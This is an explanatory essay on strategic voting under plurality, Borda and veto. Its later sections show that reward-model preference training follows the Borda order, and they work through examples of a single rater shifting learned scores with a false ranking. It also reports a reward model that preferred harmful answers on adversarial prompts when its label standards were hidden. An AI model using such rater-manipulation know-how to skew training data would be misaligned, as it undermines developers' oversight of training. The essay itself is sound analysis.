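Borda's reputation as the most manipulable rule can therefore only be a claim about frequency, because in some elections voters can manipulate plurality or veto but not Borda. Whether the claim is true depends on the electorate. With two voters and four or more candidates under IC, Borda is the most manipulable of the three rules by a wide margin. With 150 voters and three candidates, Borda is the least often manipulable by some voter.

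## How far do the figures depend on ties, preferences and information?

Borda's low share with 150 voters depends on three assumptions: a random draw breaks ties, every ranking is equally likely, and the manipulator knows all the other ballots. Changing any one of them can change the figures substantially, and sometimes reverses the order of the rules by how often they can be manipulated. With 12 voters, one voter can manipulate Borda in 31% of elections when every ranking is equally likely, but in only about 5% if the candidates lie along a line and no voter ranks the middle one last. A voter who knows only which candidate is winning can never manipulate veto without risk.

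### Comparing tied results

In the earlier plurality example, a, b and c get one vote each, and the voter who supports c ranks them cba. That voter can elect b by voting for b, but whether the voter gains from this depends on how the election treats the three-way tie.

Breaking ties by a fixed order or a random draw produces a single winner. Some authors instead treat the tied candidates as a set and leave open which of them wins, so they need a way to compare sets. One test compares the worst members first, and another compares the best members first. Under a more cautious test, due to Jerry Kelly, a voter prefers one set to another only if each of its members is at least as good as every member of the other.

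| Treatment of the tie | Does the cba voter gain by electing b? |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed order a, b, c | Yes, because a would have won |
| Random draw, stochastic dominance | No, because c loses a one-in-three chance |
| Set, worst member first | Yes, because a is no longer among the winners |
| Set, best member first | No, because c is no longer among the winners |
| Set, Kelly's test | No, because the test cannot compare the two results |

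Aleskerov and colleagues calculated the manipulable share under IC for each of these treatments. With three candidates, Kelly's test gives the same shares as a random draw.

| Rule and electorate | Fixed order | Random draw or Kelly's test | Worst member first | Best member first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality, 3 voters | 0.167 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Borda, 3 voters | 0.236 | 0.250 | 0.306 | 0.417 |
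| Veto, 3 voters | 0.264 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.611 |
| Plurality, 4 voters | 0.185 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Borda, 4 voters | 0.310 | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.403 |
| Veto, 4 voters | 0.276 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.296 |

With four voters, plurality is the most manipulable of the three rules under a random draw and the least manipulable under a fixed order.

The largest jump, from 0.111 to 0.611 for veto, comes from one kind of election, which makes up half of all profiles. Two voters put c last and one puts b last, so a wins. If one of the first two has the ranking bac, that voter can put a last instead and create a three-way tie. This is a gain if tied winners are judged by the best among them, because the voter's favourite, b, is now a winner. It is not a gain under the other tests, because c, the voter's last choice, is also a winner.

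In large electorates, the choice between these tests for sets hardly matters. With three candidates, the tests disagree only when all three scores are close, and under IC the chance of that falls as 1/n, faster than the manipulable share. The difference between a fixed order and a random draw remains in large electorates because a fixed order always removes one of the three exploitable gaps.

Aleskerov, Ivanov and colleagues used sets of winners in their samples under IAC. Veto was the most manipulable of their seven rules for almost every number of voters. Its share reached about 0.45 when voters judged sets by the worst member and 0.64 when they judged by the best. An exact count for three voters gives 36 of the 56 voting situations, also 0.64. Plurality is described as the most manipulable rule in the paper's abstract, but veto is the most manipulable in its detailed results and in the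 exact IAC shares for random ties. The order of the rules stayed the same in samples with up to 10,000 voters.

When there are more candidates than voters, whether a rule is manipulable at all can depend on the test used to compare sets of winners. Suppose two voters choose among four candidates under veto and both put d last. The other three tie, and either voter can remove their third choice from the tie by putting it last. This is a gain by stochastic dominance, which makes a quarter of all profiles manipulable. Kelly's test doesn't count it as a gain, because the second choice, who remains in the tie, is worse than the favourite, who was already in it. Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025) prove in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* that, by Kelly's test, nobody can manipulate veto when there are m ≥ 4 candidates and fewer than m−1 voters.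 The same is true of plurality with two or three voters.

### When voters resemble each other

Real voters do not rank candidates at random. Suppose a is on the left, b in the centre and c on the right, and nobody ranks b last. Four rankings remain: abc, bac, bca and cba. The table compares IC with a model in which each voter independently draws one of these four with equal chance. The figures in the right-hand column come from a hand count, not a published source. The count assumes 12 voters, random tie-breaking and a manipulator who can submit any of the six rankings.

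| Rule | All six rankings equally likely | Only the four rankings with b not last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 0.399 | 0.165 |
| Borda | 0.310 | 0.047 |
| Veto | 0.218 | 0.006 |

The centre candidate, b, now has an advantage under all three rules, so close contests are rarer. Under veto, sincere voters never put b last, so b fails to win outright only if all the voters put the same candidate last. Veto is therefore hard to manipulate here, because the result hardly depends on the ballots. Under plurality, b gets half of the first places on average, and some of the remaining close contests can't be manipulated either. If b leads a by one vote, only a voter with the ranking cab could usefully switch to a, and no voter has that ranking. With 150 voters, the share for plurality falls to about 0.02%, compared with 17% under IC.

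Preferences can also make manipulation more common. Suppose voters form two opposed camps, and each voter is equally likely to have the ranking abc or cba. With 11 voters, the camps split six to five in 45% of elections. If the abc camp is larger, the Borda scores are 12 for a, 11 for b and 10 for c, and any cba voter can force a tie between a and b by ranking b first. One voter can therefore manipulate Borda in 45% of elections, compared with 32% under IC. No voter can manipulate plurality, because nobody ranks b first and so nobody has a hopeless vote to redirect. With 12 voters, no voter can manipulate Borda either, because the gap between the two leading candidates is always an even number of points.

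These examples fit a general pattern that *Condorcet Methods are Less Susceptible to Strategic Voting*, by Wang, Cuff and Kulkarni, describes for three candidates. In its model, each voter draws a ranking from the same distribution, which can favour some rankings over others. In a large electorate, how often manipulation is possible depends on how close that distribution is to a boundary where the winner changes, and on whether any voters near the boundary have a reason to lie. Under plurality and Borda, at least one type of voter has such a reason at every boundary.

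Under rules that elect the Condorcet winner, there are some near-ties that no voter can manipulate. If a and b are nearly level in their head-to-head contest and both easily beat c, a voter who prefers b already ranks b above a, so a false ballot can't add to b's total in that contest. One such rule is the Kemeny-Young method, which elects the top candidate of the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots. Wang and colleagues found it largely strategyproof on data from their online survey about the 2012 US presidential election.

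Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi show in *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* that restricting the permitted rankings can make Borda strategyproof, but only if the restriction is very severe. They require that each candidate comes first in at least one permitted ranking, and that Borda is strategyproof for every number of voters and every fixed tie-breaking order. The only sets of rankings that meet these requirements consist of one ranking and its rotations, such as abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. With four candidates, voters may use only 4 of the 24 rankings, and with ten candidates only 10 of about 3.6 million.

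Rotation works because it fixes the point gap between any two candidates once their order is set. Candidate a gets exactly one point more than b on every permitted ballot that ranks a above b, and b gets three points more than a on the rest. A voter who prefers b therefore already gives b a three-point lead by voting truthfully, and no permitted ballot would increase it. The restriction has to apply to false ballots as well as true preferences, since a voter with the ranking abcd could otherwise submit acdb and raise a's lead over b from one point to three.

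A left-to-right order of candidates does not protect Borda in this way. In the example with two camps, the cba voter's false ballot, bca, is one of the four rankings that the order allows. Barbie and colleagues also point out that, with three candidates, the rotations are the rankings that can produce a majority cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

### What a voter can do with a poll

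The manipulable share is defined for voters who know every ballot. Annemieke Reijngoud and Ulle Endriss proposed a weaker assumption, in which all voters answer an opinion poll sincerely and the pollster publishes only part of the result. A voter then has an incentive to manipulate if some false ballot would produce a winner they prefer in at least one election that fits the published information, and would not produce a worse winner for them in any other.

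Veselova (2016), in *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?*, calculated how often at least one voter has an incentive to manipulate under IC. If a poll gives every candidate's score, the frequency for any positional rule is the same as with full information, because a voter can subtract their own sincere ballot from the totals, add a false one and see who wins. The usual assumption of full information is therefore less demanding than it sounds, since the manipulator needs only each candidate's total score.

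With less information than that, the share of manipulable elections often goes up. Suppose plurality voters learn only that c is going to win. A voter who ranks the candidates abc can safely vote for b instead of a, because the switch either changes nothing or elects b. Veselova proves that the share of elections with such a voter approaches 100% as the electorate grows, because somebody almost certainly ranks the winner last. But the chance that the switch changes the result approaches zero. This measure counts elections in which some voter has a reason to try, even though most attempts will fail, so its values are not comparable with the manipulable shares for full information.

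Small differences in what the poll reveals can matter. Veselova (2023) proves in *Information, interaction and manipulation in voting* that the limit for plurality is 1 − 1/m if the poll names all the candidates who tie for first place and a fixed order then breaks the tie. Voters then know when the candidate ranked first in that order leads alone. Nobody can unseat that candidate with one vote, because that candidate would win a tie.

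Under veto, by contrast, a voter who learns only the final winner never has a risk-free manipulation. A voter whose last choice is winning has already vetoed that candidate and can do no more. Any other voter who moves their veto gives a point to their last choice, who may be just behind the winner and could then win.

If the poll names all the tied winners, Berzi and colleagues find that whether veto can be manipulated depends on the numbers of voters and candidates. Suppose a voter with the ranking abc learns that a and b are tied. Putting b last would break the tie in a's favour, but if c is only one point behind, a and c would then tie. That is possible only if the number of voters is one more than a multiple of three. With any other number of voters, the move is safe, so veto with three candidates is manipulable. With four or more candidates, no voter can manipulate veto on this information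 if outcomes are compared by Kelly's test. Under a looser test, which counts dropping the worst candidate from a tie as a gain, veto is manipulable unless the number of voters is one more than a multiple of the number of candidates. Borda is manipulable on this information with any number of voters, and plurality with four or more voters.

The figures so far assume that only one voter acts strategically. In *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, Veselova and Karabekyan assume that each would-be manipulator expects all the others to manipulate too, and votes sincerely if a false ballot could then lead to a worse result than a sincere one. They use three candidates, 3 to 20 voters and a fixed order for ties. With full information, this caution lowers the share of elections in which somebody has an incentive to manipulate by at most 6 percentage points for plurality, 9 for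 veto and 4 for Borda. The effect is much larger with partial information. The table gives the share that remains in elections with 20 voters.

| What the poll reveals | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The order of finish | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0 |
| All candidates tied for first | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Only the final winner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Veselova and Karabekyan prove that zeros like those in the bottom row appear for every positional rule and every number of candidates once the electorate is large enough, so nobody has an incentive to manipulate on this information. In such an electorate, there is always some election consistent with the poll in which the voter's true favourite and the candidate they switched to are in a close race after the others have manipulated. The result assumes very cautious voters, who give up a false ballot because of a single bad case, however unlikely,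 so voters who weigh the chances might still manipulate.

### A voter with no information

A voter who has seen no poll might still compare the best and worst results each ballot could produce. Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, call a rule obviously manipulable if some false ballot has a better best-case result than the sincere ballot, or a better worst-case result. Their results assume at least three voters and a fixed order for breaking ties.

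Plurality and Borda are not obviously manipulable. However one voter votes, the others can usually still elect that voter's favourite or least favourite candidate, so the voter's best and worst possible outcomes stay the same. Veto is obviously manipulable exactly when there are at least two more candidates than voters.

A committee of three choosing among five candidates shows why. One member prefers candidates 1 to 5 in that order, and the tie-breaking order puts candidate 4 first and candidate 5 last. The three members can veto at most three candidates, so at least two have no vetoes and tie for first place. If the member sincerely vetoes candidate 5, the worst possible winner is candidate 4. If the member vetoes candidate 4 instead, the worst possible winner is candidate 3. Candidate 5 still cannot win, because at least one of candidates 1 to 3 has no vetoes and beats candidate 5 in the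 tie-break. The member can therefore improve the worst possible result without knowing how the others vote.

Obvious manipulations of veto are common when the list of candidates is long. Aziz and Lam drew a million random rankings for each case. With three voters, 61% of the rankings gave a voter an obvious manipulation when there were 21 candidates, and 65% did when there were 30. The manipulation depends on knowing the tie-breaking order, so it would not work in this form if ties were broken at random.

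In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit tested how well a manipulator with partial information can do on average. They trained tens of thousands of neural networks to choose one voter's ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks received different kinds of partial information about the other votes and learned which ballots improved the voter's expected result. Borda proved highly manipulable. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, did not, even though an ideal manipulator with full information could often gain by manipulating it. Counting manipulable profiles would hide this difference, because an opportunity that is easy to spot counts the same as one that only a perfectly informed voter could find.

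### When allies act too

When a false ballot would help one voter, any others with the same true ranking have the same reason to cast it. If too many do, they can end up worse off than if they had voted honestly. *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2008) calls a strategic vote safe if it cannot leave the voter worse off, however many voters with the same preferences also cast it.

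One of their examples has 94 voters under Borda.

| Ranking | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voters | 17 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

If everyone votes sincerely, b wins with 99 points, against 96 for a and 87 for c. The 17 abc voters can help a by ranking b last, since each one who reports acb moves a point from b to c. If four to eight of them do this, a wins, but if ten or more do, c wins, which is their worst result. Without a way to coordinate, each of them has to guess how many others will vote insincerely.

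The acb voters in the same election cannot make things worse for themselves, because their last choice, b, is already winning. If 13 or more of them rank c first, c wins. Slinko and White prove that some safe manipulation exists under every rule that has at least three possible winners, always elects one of them and is not dictatorial. Their definition includes votes that only work if enough allies join in, so their theorem does not imply that a single voter could have changed the result.

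Overshooting is mainly a risk of burying, because lowering one candidate necessarily gives points to another. Under plurality, voters who abandon their favourite all move to the same second choice, and extra support only helps that candidate. Slinko and White needed the tie-breaking rule to construct examples of overshooting under plurality.

### What people do, and what it costs the group

An opportunity to manipulate does no harm if nobody uses it, and even a successful manipulation may do little harm. In a laboratory study by Anna Bassi, groups of five people voted on four candidates under plurality, Borda or approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like, and were paid according to who won. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) reports that plurality gave Bassi's participants the highest total payoff but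 elected the Condorcet winner less often than the other two rules. Bassi chose elections that a player could solve by ruling out bad strategies step by step, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often people would notice an opportunity to manipulate an ordinary vote.

Ianovski and colleagues measured the damage by simulation, comparing sincere elections with elections in which one fully informed voter cast the best possible ballot. They used 15 positional rules and nine models of preferences. In most of the simulations, ten voters chose among 3 to 100 candidates. One of the three measures of welfare was the winner's sincere Borda score, scaled so that 100 means everybody ranks the winner first. The other two gave more weight to the voters least happy with the result.

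Under Borda, the manipulator caused a noticeable loss, but Borda was still the best rule by the Borda measure under IC. The loss is limited because one voter can shift the gap between two candidates by at most m−2 points, so the new winner's sincere score is at most m−2 points below the old winner's. On the 100-point scale, the loss is always less than 100/n points, or less than 10 points with ten voters.

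The heaviest losses came under rules that, like veto, make the top places worth nearly the same and low places worth much less. When everyone votes sincerely, these rules do well on measures that give priority to the unhappiest voter, but a single manipulator often removes that advantage. When voters and candidates were random points in a space and voters preferred nearby candidates, these rules were never the best, even on the measures they were designed for. The best rule in that setting gave one point to each candidate in the top half of a ballot. Candidates near the centre collected so many points that the manipulator could do little more than choose among them.

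Plurality was one of the few rules under which a manipulator usually raised welfare. A likely reason is that a voter who compromises votes for their second choice, which plurality otherwise ignores. Even so, plurality had the lowest welfare of all the rules under IC, with or without a manipulator.

Two earlier studies that Ianovski and colleagues summarize also found that strategic voting can be fairly harmless. In one, Tyler Lu and colleagues fitted a model to ballots from the Dublin West constituency and simulated groups of manipulators voting under Borda with only partial information. The groups often had a very high chance of changing the result, but the loss to sincere voters never exceeded 5%. A group is most likely to succeed when it backs a candidate whom many other voters already like.

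Aki Lehtinen simulated elections with three candidates in which all voters acted strategically on imprecise information about each candidate's support. Under plurality, strategic voting raised the chance of electing the candidate with the highest total utility from about 35% to as much as 95%. Voters with a strong preference between two candidates were more likely to vote strategically than those who were nearly indifferent, so the ballots reflected how much voters cared. Results under Borda also improved, but by less. A lone manipulator among sincere voters doesn't have this effect, because only one person's strong preferences get extra influence.

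## Does preference training combine rankings as a voting rule does?

If raters compare every pair of outputs equally often and the reward model can give each output its own score, the scores rank the outputs in the same order as a Borda count. Real training departs from these conditions in several ways, some of which amount to using a different voting rule.

### From rankings to a trained model

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the process:

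1. A rater sees a prompt (a user's request) with four to nine outputs from the model, and ranks the outputs from best to worst.
2. The developers split the ranking into pairs. Four outputs give 6 pairs, and nine give 36.
3. They train a reward model to predict which output in each pair the rater preferred. It reads a prompt and an output and returns one number.
4. They train the language model itself, known at this stage as the policy, to produce outputs with high scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model they started with.

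About 40 contractors did the rating, and the reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so training the reward model meant reconciling a good deal of disagreement.

Step 3 relies on the Bradley-Terry model. If outputs i and j have scores r<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>j</sub>, the chance that a rater prefers i is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

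If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen by a rater, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents this as the standard way to build a reward model.

Human rankings have become less central since 2022, because developers increasingly use AI models as judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, uses a large language model to label pairs, partly to save money. Other recent projects mix sources, such as *RightDiff* (2026), whose training data of about 109,000 pairs combines judgments by professional annotators with pairs of working and deliberately broken code. Some projects still use only human comparisons. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences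 for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators read pairs of long reports and chose the better one.

OpenAI still collects rankings, but has published other uses for them. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four outputs per prompt, then used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues turned the same study into a set of written criteria for good answers. To test the criteria, they produced a single crowd ranking of three outputs per prompt by averaging each output's position across raters. This is equivalent to a Borda count, since an output's average Borda score is three minus its average position. Neither publication shows how many human rankings OpenAI still uses to fit reward models.

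### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Suppose n raters each rank the same outputs, and the developers split every ranking into pairwise comparisons. An output wins one comparison for each output that a rater ranks below it. With four outputs, a rater's first choice gets three wins, the second two, the third one and the last none. These wins equal the points that Borda assigns, so the total number of wins for output i, W<sub>i</sub>, is its Borda score.

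The logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to all the raters' choices is

Σ W<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub> − n Σ ln(e<sup>r<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>r<sub>j</sub></sup>),

where the left-hand sum runs over outputs and the right-hand sum over pairs. The rankings affect this formula only through the win totals. Two sets of rankings with the same Borda scores therefore lead to the same fitted scores, even if the raters disagree about quite different pairs.

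At the best fit, the model predicts the same number of wins for each output as that output actually got. If i has a higher fitted score than j, the model predicts that i will do better than j against every other output and will win more than half of its comparisons with j. The model then predicts more wins in total for i than for j, so i actually won more. The fitted scores and the Borda scores therefore put the outputs in the same order, although the gaps between fitted scores need not be proportional to the gaps between Borda scores.

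This argument holds even if the raters disagree and the Bradley-Terry model describes them incorrectly. The result is also much older than language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation that sets predicted wins equal to actual wins back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits the link with Borda to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues.

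### One false ranking

The earlier election with three voters and four candidates works the same way with raters and outputs. Two raters rank the outputs abcd, and the third truly ranks them bacd but reports bdca.

In the sincere rankings, output d loses every comparison, so lowering its score always improves the fit, and no finite score is best. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes this as a drawback of the model and gives a procedure for handling such data. Machine learning usually handles it with regularization, which adds a penalty for large scores. The scores below come from a short calculation that uses a penalty of half the sum of the squared scores, not from a published source. A penalty of this kind keeps the Borda order.

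| | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins with sincere rankings | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Fitted scores | 1.06 | 0.75 | −0.43 | −1.39 |
| Wins with the false ranking | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Fitted scores | 0.40 | 0.68 | −0.40 | −0.68 |

The false ranking moves b above a in the combined result, even though the rater ranks b above a in both the true and the false ranking. The rater answers falsely only about other pairs, claiming to prefer c to a, d to a and d to c. Output a therefore loses two more comparisons, and its score falls below b's.

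The reward model's scores then change the policy. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result as

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e<sup>βr</sup>,

where r is the output's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the starting model produces all four outputs equally often. With β = 1, the false ranking lowers the probability of a from 49% to 32%, and raises that of b from 36% to 42%. With β = 10, the probability of a falls from 96% to 6%. The Borda order governs how much each output's probability grows or shrinks, and not the probability itself. If the starting model strongly favours an output, that output can remain the most common one despite a mediocre score.

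### When raters differ in ways the model cannot see

A reward model usually receives the prompt and the output, but no information about who judged them or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context", which includes the rater's identity, the rater's instructions and passing errors of judgment. They prove that, with unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate score for each output, standard preference learning combines judgments across hidden contexts according to Borda. They point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport.

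One of their examples is equivalent to ten raters with these rankings:

| Ranking | Raters | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abc | 6 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| bca | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| cba | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Six of the ten raters put a first, and it has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c. But the Borda scores are 13 for b, 12 for a and 5 for c, so the reward model prefers b. Output b scores higher than a because nine raters rank b above c, while only six rank a above c. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of result, in which the output that wins every majority contest does not come first, among the weaknesses that preference training inherits from Borda.

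No method that uses only comparisons can reliably find the output with the highest average value, because one rater's slight preference for b counts as much as another's urgent need for a. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. If most users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, although the poorer students lose far more than the others gain.

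An experiment with artificial data tested whether a trained model combines preferences as the Borda count does. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone, while each option from 0.8 upward was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal chance. The upper options were therefore the best on average. Under Borda, they rank only about level with options worth 0.4, because half the time they are worth nothing and lose to almost everything. The learned scores closely matched the Borda count, not the average values.

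A further experiment trained a reward model on real conversations. Half of the labels rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones, but the training data did not show which standard applied. The model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. This shows that hidden context can make a reward model less safe in practice, but it doesn't test whether the model follows the Borda order, because nobody knows the full set of preferences behind the labels.

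### Uneven comparisons

Splitting full rankings into pairs ensures that each pair of outputs appears equally often, which isn't guaranteed when pairs are collected separately. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which studies websites that rank AI models by users' votes, proves that the match with Borda holds when the numbers of comparisons are equal and warns that it may fail otherwise.

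Preference training still amounts to a modified Borda count if the developers draw both outputs in each pair independently from the same pool. Halpern and colleagues show that an output's fitted score then rises with its chance of beating a random rival from that pool. Common outputs carry more weight as opponents, so the choice of which outputs to sample can determine which one comes first.

In the ten-rater example, b's win rate against c is 30 percentage points higher than a's. Its win rate against either a or b is 10 points lower than a's, if an output's comparison with itself counts as a tie. So b comes first only if c makes up more than a quarter of the pool. Suppose the pool contains two paraphrases of a, two of b and one of c, and the raters have no preference between paraphrases. Then c makes up a fifth of the pool, and the paraphrases of a get the highest scores. Adding another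 paraphrase of c raises its share to a third and puts b first, even though the raters' preferences are unchanged.

Near-duplicates like these are common when a language model writes the candidates. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) uses the same equivalence in a proof, replacing an output that raters see more often with several identical copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours. It prevents a new near-duplicate from changing the scores much, but somebody still has to decide how to measure closeness.

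Even this modified match can fail if some pairs appear more often for other reasons. Suppose a wins 81 of its 90 comparisons with c and 4 of its 10 with b, while b and c are never compared. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines an output's Borda score as the share of its comparisons that it wins, so a scores 85% and b scores 60%. But the Bradley-Terry model gives b the higher score, because b beat a in 6 of their 10 comparisons and most of a's wins came against c, a weaker opponent.

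### Scores that depend on shared features

The proof of the Borda order assumes that each output's score can be set independently. A real reward model calculates all scores with the same network, so raising one output's score also changes the scores of others. The shared network lets the model judge outputs that no rater has seen. If each prompt goes to a single rater, the Borda order for that prompt is just the rater's own ranking. The network then combines raters' judgments, and has to reconcile their disagreements, only when it fits their rankings of similar outputs from different prompts.

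*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simple case, fitted scores can reverse a preference that every rater shares. In this case, each output has a fixed list of numerical features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Developers can adjust the weights but not the individual scores.

The proof uses three outputs and a near-copy of each. The table gives a numerical version with three raters. Two rank the outputs a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the third ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The best-fitting weights are about 0.42 for the first feature and 0.09 for the second.

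| Output | First feature | Second feature | Borda score | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.93 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.51 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 7 | −0.04 |

All three raters prefer c′ to c, and Borda also ranks c′ higher, by 7 points to 4, but the reward model ranks c′ last. Most of the comparisons are between outputs that differ widely on the first feature, and two of the three raters prefer the output with more of it. The fit therefore gives that feature a positive weight, which lowers the score of c′ relative to c. Ranking c′ above c would improve the fit for one kind of pair and worsen it for many others.

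The model can reproduce each rater's ranking with some choice of weights. Weights of 1 and 3 produce the majority's ranking, and −1 and 0 produce the other one. (Ge and colleagues give 1 and 1 for the majority, which would put c above c′, but their theorem doesn't depend on this slip.) The reversal therefore comes from combining the raters, not from features too crude to represent any one rater's ranking. It also contradicts the majority's ranking, which the model could have reproduced exactly.

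The theorem covers many fitting methods besides Bradley-Terry, and it holds even when raters supply complete rankings. But it shows only that reversals can happen. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and the example depends on carefully placed near-copies. Real reward models also usually learn their features during training instead of keeping them fixed. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to richer reward models.

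Ge and colleagues propose a replacement based on Copeland. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the output that wins the most majority contests among those that some set of weights could put there. It never reverses a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another algorithm for the same setting. On artificial and real preference data, the algorithm violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than a Bradley-Terry model with fixed features did.

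### Other training methods

Many developers train without a separate reward model, but this does not avoid Borda. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces the reward model's score with the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with enough data, these log ratios follow the Borda order, weighted by how often each output appears as an opponent. Identity preference optimization, a related method, uses the weighted Borda score directly as its objective.

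Changing the labels can change which voting rule preference training follows. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before training and keep only the winner. This replaces Borda with Copeland. In the ten-rater example, a wins both of its majority contests and comes first. In the example with three raters and four outputs, the false ranking no longer helps b, because a still beats each of the others by two raters to one.

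Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose outputs raters would prefer, at least half the time, to those of any rival policy, without scoring individual outputs. If one output beats every other by majority and there is no penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the policy always produces that output, which in the ten-rater example is again a.

A system can also use Borda's arithmetic without the Bradley-Terry model. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), an AI judge trained or prompted with human annotations compares each new output with every other output in a group, on a scale from −2 to +2. The output's reward is its average margin over the others. This is close to a Borda count with graded comparisons, but the ballots come from the AI judge, and people influence them only through the annotations.

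### Other ways of asking raters

Preference training on full rankings leads to Borda because splitting rankings into pairs discards information needed for plurality and veto. If one rater ranks the outputs bac and another ranks them cab, every pair splits one to one. The same is true if the rankings are abc and cba. But under plurality, b and c tie in the first case, while a and c tie in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only positional rule whose result can always be worked out from the share of raters who prefer each output in each pair.

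Developers can get plurality or veto by asking raters a different question. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions early work in which raters only selected the best output. Counting these choices gives plurality. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives the same order if developers treat each choice as a win over every other output, because an output's fitted score is then the logarithm of its number of first places, plus a constant. If raters only flag the worst output, and developers treat it as losing to all the others, the fitted score is minus the logarithm of the number of last places, plus a constant, which gives the same order as veto.

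The earlier ten-voter election shows how much this can matter. Two raters have the ranking abc, three acb, four bca and one cba. The table gives the fitted scores for each question, shifted to average zero.

| What raters are asked to do | Matching rule | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the best output | Plurality | 0.61 | 0.39 | −1.00 |
| Rank all the outputs | Borda | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
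| Flag the worst output | Veto | −0.48 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

The same ten people, answering honestly, train the reward model to score a, b or c highest, depending on which question they are asked. These matches again hold only if every rater sees the same outputs and each output has its own score. Numerical ratings and written critiques, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as other forms of preference data, match no positional rule because they contain more information than a ranking.

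In preference training, raters most often choose the better of two outputs. With only two outputs, plurality, Borda and veto all reduce to a majority vote, which is strategyproof.

The protection holds only if the rater's answer affects just the pair being compared. A reward model also uses that answer to score other outputs, so a rater may gain on those outputs by answering falsely about this pair. The rater who lifted b above a did so without lying about that pair.

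## Do the frequency results apply to one rater in preference training?

The frequency results apply when a few raters pick one output for one prompt, but not when raters' judgments train a shared reward model. Even in the first case, impartial culture (IC) is a poor model of how the raters judge. With a shared reward model, one rater can almost always gain something by misreporting, but the gain is small and shrinks as the number of raters grows.

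### A few raters choosing one output

Suppose five raters each rank three outputs for one prompt, and the developers keep the winner as an example of a good answer. This is an ordinary election with five voters and three candidates. Under IC, Pritchard and Wilson's exact shares of manipulable elections of this size are between 32% and 38% for Borda, plurality and veto.

Under plurality, some rater can manipulate the result in 37.0% of elections, all of which have first-place votes split two, two and one. Only the rater whose first choice no one else shares can manipulate these elections, so a rater picked in advance can manipulate only 7.4% of all elections.

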